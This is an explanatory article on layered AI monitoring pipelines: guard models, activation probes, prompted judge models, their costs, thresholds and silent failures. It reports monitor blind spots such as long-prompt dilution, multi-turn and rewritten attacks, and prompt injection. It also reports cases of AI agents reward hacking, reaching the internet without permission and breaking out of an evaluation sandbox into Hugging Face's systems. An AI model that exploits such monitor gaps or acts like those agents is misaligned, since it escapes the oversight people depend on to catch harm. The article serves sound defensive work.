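# Specialist and generalist monitors in layered AI oversight pipelines

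## What a layered monitoring pipeline is and how it can fail silently

A layered monitoring pipeline is a set of checks that an AI developer runs on its models while they are in use. The cheapest check runs first and reads all the traffic, and more expensive checks then read only part of it. Each automated check is called a monitor. It reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its output) and reports whether something is wrong.

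Developers use monitors against misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and against misbehaviour by AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. It might misbehave by breaking out of the test environment its developer confined it to. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training fails often enough to matter. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's work on cyber misuse, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough to prevent misuse on their own.

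### Three layers, and why nobody runs only the best one

The first layer uses little compute and is usually a specialist monitor, trained to detect a fixed set of harms. Some specialists are guard models, small language models that label a text safe or unsafe against a list of categories. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read the watched model's internal activations instead of its text. The next layer is a generalist monitor, a general-purpose language model prompted with a written policy to judge a conversation or an agent's actions. Human reviewers come last. A monitor escalates a case when it passes the case on instead of deciding it. In a cascade, each monitor needs more resources than the one before it and receives only the cases that one escalates.

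Real pipelines often split the middle layer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human response. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a shorter pipeline in which light classifiers screen every exchange and escalate only the suspicious ones to classifiers that use more compute.

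The main reason not to run the best monitor on everything is cost. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 monitoring systems, gives a hypothetical example: one system detects 95% of harmful cases at $1 per call with a three-second delay, and another detects 90% at $0.001 per call with a delay of a tenth of a second. At a million calls a day, the first would cost $1,000,000 a day and the second $1,000. Real price differences are also large. In the benchmark's tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, closed frontier generalists cost roughly 10 to 100 times as much as specialists. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a language model to check every interaction could double the cost of a service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors.

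Probes need little extra compute because the watched model has already computed the activations they read. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured only a 0.6% loss in output speed with 64 concurrent users when the probe ran on one extra graphics processor. However, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that linear probes, the simplest kind, did only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the watched model.

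The monitor that uses the most compute is not always the most accurate. In its 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons from a written policy, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform the model, and that it can be slow and require a lot of compute.

Delay matters separately from cost because the user has to wait when a monitor runs before the reply. Waibl and colleagues found that the median specialist was about five times faster than the median generalist on ordinary content moderation. Human reviewers' time is even scarcer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, describes reviewers as often overwhelmed by the volume of cases and by the difficulty of applying complex policies consistently.

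Layering reduces the compute needed for monitoring but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with classifiers on the activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) and escalates concerns to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The pipeline still uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

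### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

A monitor can run while the model works and stop the next step, or it can read the transcript later. OpenAI has used both designs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's monitor for these agents reviewed sessions after they ended. A 2026 OpenAI post on long-running models describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

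The pipeline OpenAI announced in August 2026 falls between these. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the flag is a false positive, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors first flag it.

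Whether an hour is too long depends on the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) follows one simulated agent through a phishing attack. The agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A flag at message 25 can prevent the theft, but one at message 71 can only document it, because the data has already been sent and nobody can recall it.

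Pramod and colleagues define the harm window as the period from the first harmful commitment to the action that completes the harm, and they credit a monitor only if its first flag falls within that window. The median window was 10 messages long when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, but only 2 when the harmful instruction was hidden in outside content the agent read, such as an email (a prompt injection).

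Review after the fact is still useful because it can use a slow, expensive monitor without keeping anyone waiting, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of interrupting a legitimate customer. A developer can therefore reasonably use a more sensitive monitor for later review than for blocking.

### One service, one specialist, one day

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 200 are harmful. The base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful, is then 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

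A specialist gives each conversation a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kramár and colleagues call $\tau$. Their probe computes a score between 0 and 1 from the activations. Lowering $\tau$ catches more harmful conversations but also causes more false alarms. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

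Let this specialist have 90% recall and a 1% FPR. It flags 180 of the 200 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,800 harmless ones, which is 9,998. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, follows from recall $r$, FPR $f$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{180}{180 + 9{,}998} \approx 1.8\%$$

The monitor flags about 55 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, the day's 10,178 flags would take about 850 hours, or 106 eight-hour shifts. Raising the threshold to bring the false positive rate down to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000. Precision would still be only 15%, even on the generous assumption that the stricter threshold missed no additional harmful conversations.

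Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many harmful samples. Waibl and colleagues' test set for harmful requests has 1,100 harmful samples and 300 benign ones. On that mixture, the same specialist would have a precision of 99.7%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed FPR instead of the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall.

Their ceiling for the FPR is 10%, however, which would mean flagging nearly 100,000 harmless conversations a day in the imagined service. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of benign traces, which would mean about 50,000 a day. Such settings are fine for comparing monitors and perhaps for feeding a second automated layer, but no team of reviewers could work through that many flags directly.

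The base rate also affects calibration, which is how closely a monitor's scores match the actual frequency of harm. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 70% of the conversations it scores at 0.7 are harmful. A specialist calibrated on a test set where 80% of conversations are harmful will greatly overstate the probability of harm in traffic where only one in 5,000 is. A developer can rescale the scores, but this requires an estimate of the true base rate, which usually comes from what the monitors have caught.

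### The domain edge

The 90% in the example was measured on a test set, and developers tend to build test sets from the same kinds of cases as the training data. Suppose 40 of the 200 harmful conversations are of a kind absent from the specialist's training data, and it catches only 20% of those.

| Harmful conversations | Number | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 160 | 144 | 16 | 90% |
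| Unlike the training data | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 152 | 48 | 76% |

True recall is 76%, but recall on the test set is still 90%. The 40 unfamiliar conversations lie at the domain edge, where cases stop resembling a monitor's training data or what its policy describes. They make up a fifth of the harmful conversations and two-thirds of the misses.

Even ordinary inputs can fall outside a specialist's domain. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. They deliberately tested on long prompts that they had kept out of training; a team that tested only on short prompts would have missed the failure. The guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection. A generalist's coverage is also limited, because its written policy doesn't address every case. Pramod and colleagues argue that nobody can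 list every harmful intent in advance, so any safety specification is incomplete and benchmark results probably overestimate real safety.

The service's staff would be unlikely to notice the drop from 90% to 76% by counting flags. Total flags fall by only 28, from 10,178 to 10,150, while chance alone moves the daily number of false alarms by about 100 in either direction. Even perfect review of every flag would not reveal the drop. Reviewers who confirmed 152 harmful conversations and trusted the 90% figure would conclude that there had been 169 that day instead of 200, and would mistake the missing cases for good behaviour by users.

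A silent failure is a harmful case that passes with no flag, no low-confidence signal and no later record of the miss. Some of the 48 misses may not be silent, because a score just under the threshold indicates doubt, which a cascade can use. In Kramár and colleagues' design, the probe decides alone only when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. The dangerous misses score as low as a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. Only an audit of a random sample of the traffic that no monitor flagged has much chance of finding them, and in this service the sample would contain about one miss per 20,600 conversations.

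### Four ways to lose a case

A pipeline can miss a harmful case because the first layer gives it a low score, a later layer clears it, a human dismisses it, or no monitor was running. The first-layer monitor's recall measures only the first of these failures.

Missing coverage is the simplest failure and leaves the least evidence, because there is no score to look up. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for these evaluations to measure the models' full capabilities, and its monitoring did not cover all training and inference runs that used tools.

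In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI states that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own hindsight estimate, about a system it expanded after the event. It is good evidence that there was a gap in coverage, though it says little about how the system will perform on a new kind of incident. Coverage limits how much harm every later stage can catch. If the specialist in the example ran on only 80% of traffic, and harm were spread evenly, its 76% recall would mean catching 61% of the harm in the service.

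A cascade normally stops when the first layer scores a case low, so the better monitors in later layers never receive the case. All 48 misses in the example happened this way, so a stronger generalist in the second layer would not catch any of them.

When the generalist clears a case that the specialist flagged, the logs, if the developer keeps them, contain a disagreement that someone could check. But the generalist's wrong clearances are mixed in with the thousands of false alarms it is there to spare people from reading. If it wrongly cleared 15 of the 152 harmful conversations the specialist flagged, reviewers would receive 137 of the original 200, and a developer who published only the specialist's flag rate would overstate how many harmful conversations reach reviewers.

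Staff also dismissed an alert in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents in an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month earlier.

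The breach began on 11 July, two weeks after the alert, and the agents used a separate weakness, so stopping the June run might not have prevented it. OpenAI concedes, though, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can debate that decision because the alert is dated and there is a record of what the staff advised. There is no such record when a harmful case scores low or no monitor reads it, so known incidents probably under-represent both kinds of failure.

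## Specialist monitors, from guard models to activation probes

Developers of a specialist monitor determine much of what it will miss before they deploy it. They fix a taxonomy (a list of harms), gather or write labelled examples, train a classifier on them and choose a threshold. Guard models and activation probes are both built this way.

### Guard models

Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reads both text and images, and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Its taxonomy has 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, indiscriminate weapons, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, according to the model's documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

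A guard model of this type is a language model trained to give a very short answer. The previous version, Llama Guard 3, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it also lists the categories violated. To get a score, Meta uses the model's probability for the first token as the probability of "unsafe", according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the training in more detail. The team wrote a policy with nine categories, collected a few prompts for each and had language models generate more, using keywords to vary them. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe responses, so the team took those from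 base models, which lack that training. The dataset has more than 1.19 million samples.

People labelled only some of these samples. Other Qwen models labelled the rest by vote, and the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. That is good agreement, but Qwen3Guard has probably learned any mistakes the voting models share.

Qwen3Guard gives one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or controversial. The third is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy of the service. The team had few examples with that label, so it manufactured them:

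1. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe samples, so that one model was strict and the other loose.
2. Both models labelled the second half, and the samples on which they disagreed became controversial.
3. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

In strict mode Qwen3Guard counts controversial cases as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts them as safe. A cascade could escalate them instead.

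Qwen3Guard's headline scores understate the importance of the choice of mode. The largest model has an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English benchmarks of prompts, against 75.9 for Llama Guard 4, but the Qwen Team calculated its 90.0 average by taking the better mode on each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Loose mode scores much higher on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9) and strict mode scores much higher on Aegis (91.4 against 76.0), presumably because the people who labelled these benchmarks drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A developer has to choose a mode for live traffic without labels to show which one works better.

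One version of Qwen3Guard reads a complete prompt or response. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes a streaming version that judges the text token by token, with one output for the safety verdict and another for the category of harm. A service using the streaming version can therefore cut off a harmful answer partway through. The Qwen Team reports that streaming reduces accuracy only modestly.

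### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces an activation vector $h$, a list of typically thousands of numbers. A linear probe turns one such vector into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it.

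A prompt has many tokens, so the probe has to pool their scores into one. The simplest way is to average $w \cdot h$ over all the tokens, or to take the maximum. An attention probe instead computes a weighted average with learned weights. In the Gemini study below, the choice of pooling method determines whether the probe catches nearly all long attacks or misses nearly all of them.

With $h$ already computed, the probe does very little further computation. If $h$ has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe does about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a guard model with 12 billion parameters does roughly 12 billion, or three million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) similarly reports that probes needed six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models used as monitors, which were about as accurate.

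Most of the engineering work is getting the activations out of the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for this. The delay it adds to each step grows with the number of tokens and layers the probes read and the time each probe takes, but does not depend on the size of the monitored model. In the simplest setting, a probe can stop a request before the next token appears, but in vLLM, an engine for serving many requests at once, at least one more token usually appears first.

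A probe that passed all its tests can also fail in deployment. Khatri found that in one family of models on vLLM, reading activations from the obvious place gives a different quantity from the one probes are usually trained on. The library corrects for this, but without the correction a probe would still produce scores between 0 and 1 that would mean very little. Operators also have to decide what happens when a probe takes too long. If the probe is set to "fail open", generation continues and that text goes unchecked.

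### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model. The training set was small by the standards of guard models, with 3,175 examples, nearly all short.

The researchers then tested the probes on traffic that differed from the training data in ways they expected to meet in production:

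- prompts of up to about a million tokens;
- harmless coding requests from a different Google product;
- conversations that become malicious only after several turns;
- known jailbreaks;
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to get past a monitor.

They also used "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax worked.

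They chose each threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In an earlier version, they had used a weight of fifty. With that weight, the design they eventually selected flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

The change in length had the largest effect:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
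|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe (maximum over tokens) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

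Averaging fails because a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of an attack scores +10 before the sigmoid and each harmless token scores −2. A 500-token attack on its own averages +10. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average falls to −1.99, almost the same as the −2 of a harmless prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but not enough to offset the number of harmless ones.

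Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one, so an attack can't be averaged away and a single odd token has less effect. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that automatically searches for better programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at a form of maximum pooling. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked too, but raised training costs 22-fold.

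The selected probe had a weighted average test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash has the lowest error in the paper's results table, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probe designs outperforms all the language models. A safer reading is that the best probes come close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

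Performance also varies widely by kind of attack, which the average doesn't show. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%.

Pairing the probe with Flash helps because they make different mistakes. In the best pairing, Flash checked only the cases to which the probe gave middling scores, about 8% of the total according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. This pair had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The size of the gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers found the best setting by trying out thresholds on the test data. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error, possibly because the probe was already right about some cases that Flash gets wrong.

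The study covers only prompts, and its main results concern one kind of harm. But it is unusually close to practice, because its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

A probe can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes probes for reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by exploiting a bug or manipulating the grader. Goodfire examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs.

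The researchers began with simple synthetic examples of code and used a method called difference-in-means. It averages the activations over the examples that show the behaviour, averages them over the examples that don't, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

The resulting direction works like the weights of a linear probe. To check what it represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage is code, which is decent evidence that the direction tracks something broader than the style of the synthetic examples.

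Goodfire reports that the probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. The company defines reward hacking broadly, counting, for example, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. A narrower definition would presumably give a lower rate than 50% to 96%.

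The high base rate also makes these probes much easier to use than a misuse monitor. If half of all runs contain hacking, a probe with 90% recall and a 10% FPR has a precision of 90%. If only one case in 5,000 were harmful, as in the imagined service above, the same probe's precision would be 0.2%.

A probe's usefulness depends on what other checks are available. The LessWrong forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that probes contribute little where a program can check the agent's output for cheating. Probes are more promising for behaviour that is harder to check.

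Probes may also stop working when the watched model is trained further, because training changes its activations. A guard model is less exposed to this problem because it reads text. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested the problem with a more elaborate activation monitor, which tracks how a model's internal states change over the course of an answer. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. Further training then made the model hack more, and the unchanged monitor still detected the behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one coding model and one kind of misbehaviour.

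### Silent failures at the domain edge

A linear probe can give an unfamiliar harm a confident low score because the score depends only on the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $w$. If the activation for a new kind of harm has no component along $w$, then $w \cdot h$ is about 0 and the score is about $\sigma(b)$. With $b = -4$ that is 0.018, a score that an ordinary request for a recipe might also get. Neither the probe's score nor the output of a guard model limited to "safe" or "unsafe" can indicate that an input is unlike anything in the training data.

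Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", does not solve this problem. Training samples got that label when a strict and a loose model disagreed on them, so the classifier learns from them where the existing policy is ambiguous. A harm that both models missed was labeled safe in the training data.

The two guard models also have different gaps. Meta's taxonomy leaves out jailbreaks, while Qwen3Guard's leaves out specialised advice. Qwen3Guard also has a broad category for unethical acts, which may catch some of what the other categories leave out if the training data contained similar cases. Neither taxonomy has a category for reward hacking, so an agent that cheats on its own tests could easily pass both guard models with a low score.

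A guard model can have gaps in the forms of text it handles, as well as in the subjects. The Qwen Team tested guard models on the reasoning and responses of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 59.3, eight points below its average across all the tests of responses. The middle-sized Qwen3Guard, whose training data included such reasoning, scored 84.0, about the same as its average.

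Classifiers can also rely on surface features of past examples. Training on the bomb and cake pair teaches a guard model to ignore the word "make", but the model can still use "bomb" as a cue and could flag a student's question about the history of bombing. Hard negatives are meant to correct this, but they only partly succeed. In the Gemini study, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of the short hard negatives. These errors are at least visible among the flagged prompts, whereas a harmful request without the usual features is not flagged at all.

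How well probes transfer to new data is disputed. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post, describes tests on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It concludes that what a probe learns could depend largely on its dataset, and warns that a monitor which works only on familiar data gives false confidence. McKenzie and colleagues had better results with probes trained on synthetic data to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. On varied real-world data, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

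But AUROC measures only ranking. A monitor can rank cases well on unfamiliar data and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its threshold, because a threshold and calibration chosen for familiar data may not suit other data. One MultiMax variant in the Gemini study flagged 1.1% of harmless short prompts and, at the same threshold, 82% of harmless long ones. Operators would notice that many false alarms within the hour. Missed attacks are harder to notice because they raise no alarm, and the averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

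The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, but tests on familiar data did not reveal this weakness. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the probe did as well as any other design, with a median AUROC of 0.98.

### The case for specialists

Defenders of specialists reply that a developer can retrain one on new cases. The Gemini study supports this for long prompts, where training on the right data cut the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1.3%. Retraining a probe on short prompts also takes little compute. After storing the activations once, the researchers could train each design 100 times from different starting points and keep the best version. Retraining a guard model takes more work, since someone has to produce new labelled text and train billions of parameters again.

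They also argue that a narrow monitor is easier to test. The Gemini probes had only one kind of harm to detect, so Kramár and colleagues could build separate test sets for different kinds of traffic and report nine error rates for each design. A developer who repeats such tests before every release can see what has got worse. It is much harder to say what a complete set of tests would contain for a monitor that is supposed to catch anything harmful.

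Both arguments are sound for harms that someone has already identified. But retraining requires examples of what the monitor missed, and a silent failure leaves none. Even a few examples may not be enough. The Gemini training set included 41 multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test set.

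## Generalist monitors, or language models prompted to judge

A generalist monitor, which researchers often call a judge, is a language model whose prompt contains a written policy. If the monitor misses a kind of harm, a developer only has to add a description of that harm to the policy and can run the new version the same day, whereas a specialist has to be retrained on examples of the harm.

Anthropic used a prompted model as a judge after a setting meant for internal use turned off its biological-weapons filters, and the logging of flagged traffic, on contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content and ran it over every human turn from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's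 own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search required only a prompt and no new training data, but this review could not catch misuse that the model had failed to flag.

A developer can also use a general model for a narrow task. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of prompted or fine-tuned Claude models that run at the same time, each monitoring for specific types of harm.

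### The judge's input, question and answer

A judge can read as little as its policy and the one tool call an agent proposes to make, or as much as the agent's full transcript. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges that check each step of a security-testing agent before the step runs, describes the options in between. One replaces each tool output with a summary written by another instance of the same model. Another includes the agent's written reasoning, which may be untrustworthy if the agent is misaligned.

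A judge that checks an agent step by step has to reread the earlier messages at every step, so the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of messages, as Pramod and colleagues point out. If a transcript has 30 messages of 200 tokens each, reading every message once takes 6,000 tokens, while rereading everything so far at each message takes 93,000.

Arike and colleagues (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, found that monitors often do better with less information. Arike's team proposed a method called extract-and-evaluate, in which one model call copies quotes from the transcript and a second call scores only those quotes.

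Condensing the transcript can go wrong too. Pramod and colleagues tried another design in which one role read and summarized the untrusted content and a second role gave the verdict. About a quarter of the harmless transcripts got the maximum score, apparently because the summary had primed the second role. Any threshold that flags anything therefore has an FPR of at least about 25%.

The developer also has to choose what question to ask the judge. A content-framed judge assesses whether the text of a conversation, or the goal behind it, is harmful, while an action-framed judge assesses what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent opens an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential files, ignores the instruction and carries on with its task. A content-framed judge could reasonably flag this transcript because the instruction is harmful, but an action-framed judge would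 have no reason to, because the agent didn't follow it.

A generalist monitor can answer with a bare verdict, a score or a written reason. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliably language models detect misbehaviour, compares a plain yes-or-no format with one that also requires the judge to quote its evidence. The quote makes a flag quicker to check. But the judge only has to supply one when it detects misbehaviour, so when it misses misbehaviour, a reviewer has no quoted evidence to check.

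A score is more useful in a cascade than a verdict because the developer can move the threshold. Most of the judges that Pramod and colleagues tested wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A judge's score for the same text can vary between runs, so the researchers averaged five runs for the models they hosted themselves.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the benchmark in October 2026 to compare these choices on the same transcripts. They tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompted judges. The other three used guard models: Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 with its own policy, and Llama Guard 4 with a policy the researchers wrote.

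The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

- 582 in which a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and 583 ordinary tasks of the same shape;
- 582 more split goals, with unrelated harmless requests mixed in between the harmful steps;
- 2,828 in which a tool result contains an injected instruction, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and refuses in 947;
- 1,644 copies of split-goal transcripts that end with the agent refusing.

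The harmful goals and injected instructions came from two existing datasets. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's side of the split-goal conversations and continued the recorded injection runs. It also made up the tool outputs, so no real tool ran. The researchers repeated the main tests with judges from other model families to check that the results didn't depend on Gemma judging its own writing.

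With Gemma as the judge, four of the configurations performed as follows. Recall is measured at an FPR of at most 10%, and "in window" is the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag fell inside the harm window defined in the first section.

| Judge reads | Judge rates | Split goals: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | Action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
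| Transcript so far | Content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
| Transcript so far | Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracted quotes | Action | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

AUC is another name for the AUROC of the previous section. The content-framed judge is ahead by only 0.008 on split goals and is close to chance on injection. It has no recall figure for injection because even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

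The content-framed judge gives high scores to all the injection transcripts, including the 947 harmless ones, because they all contain a malicious instruction. Part of the collapse therefore comes from how the researchers defined "harmless". In live traffic, most harmless transcripts contain no injected instruction, so the same judge would raise far fewer false alarms, and a security team might want to hear about a failed attack anyway. But the judge still couldn't distinguish the agents that obeyed the instruction, which are the only ones that need stopping, from those that didn't.

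Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the monitor miss more attacks. One content-framed judge that reasoned step by step did stay within the 10% limit on injection, but at that setting it caught only 22% of the attacks. A developer who tuned it until the complaints stopped would have little reason to suspect that it was missing the other 78%.

A stronger model did not make up for a badly chosen question. The researchers ran both whole-transcript judges on Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On injection, the content-framed judge had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.71 at every size, while the action-framed judge improved from 0.81 on the smallest model to 0.98 on the largest. On split goals, both judges had an AUC of at least 0.90 at every size.

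Action framing doesn't entirely stop a judge from reacting to talk that sounds harmful. When the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step, action-framed judges on most models still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The content-framed judge scored the refusal message itself 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on every model but the smallest. In a live service, many of these flags would involve users whose request the model was about to decline anyway.

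The benchmark is synthetic, and its attacks were not designed to get past the judges. Pramod and colleagues say that a developer can't infer from good results on it how the judges would perform against a deliberate adversary.

### Why a high AUC can go with poor timing

To calculate AUC, the researchers gave each transcript the highest score that any of its messages received. If $s_t$ is the judge's score at message $t$, then

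$$\text{AUC} = P\left(\max_t s_t^{\text{harmful}} > \max_t s_t^{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

with a tie counting as half. At an AUC of 0.95, the harmful transcript in a random pair has the higher peak about 95 times in 100. The position of the peak makes no difference. A judge that gives a 9 to message 3 gets the same credit as one that gives a 9 to message 25, even if the agent did nothing harmful before message 25.

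The harm window takes position into account, and by this measure the results for split goals are much lower. Across most configurations, recall was 78% to 96%, but only 14% to 50% of first flags fell inside the window. Nearly all of the difference came from flags that were too early. The researchers read 21 of these early flags. Many were on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one came before the transcript contained anything harmful.

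A single threshold makes this hard to fix. If a judge scores an agent 7 for drafting a phishing email and 9 for starting to send it, a threshold of 8 flags the agent at the right time. But if the worst action in another transcript scores only 7, that threshold misses it. Lowering the threshold to 7 catches the second transcript but flags the first one too early. Injection is easier to flag at the right time because the agent usually acts right after reading the instruction, so there is little earlier activity to set off the judge.

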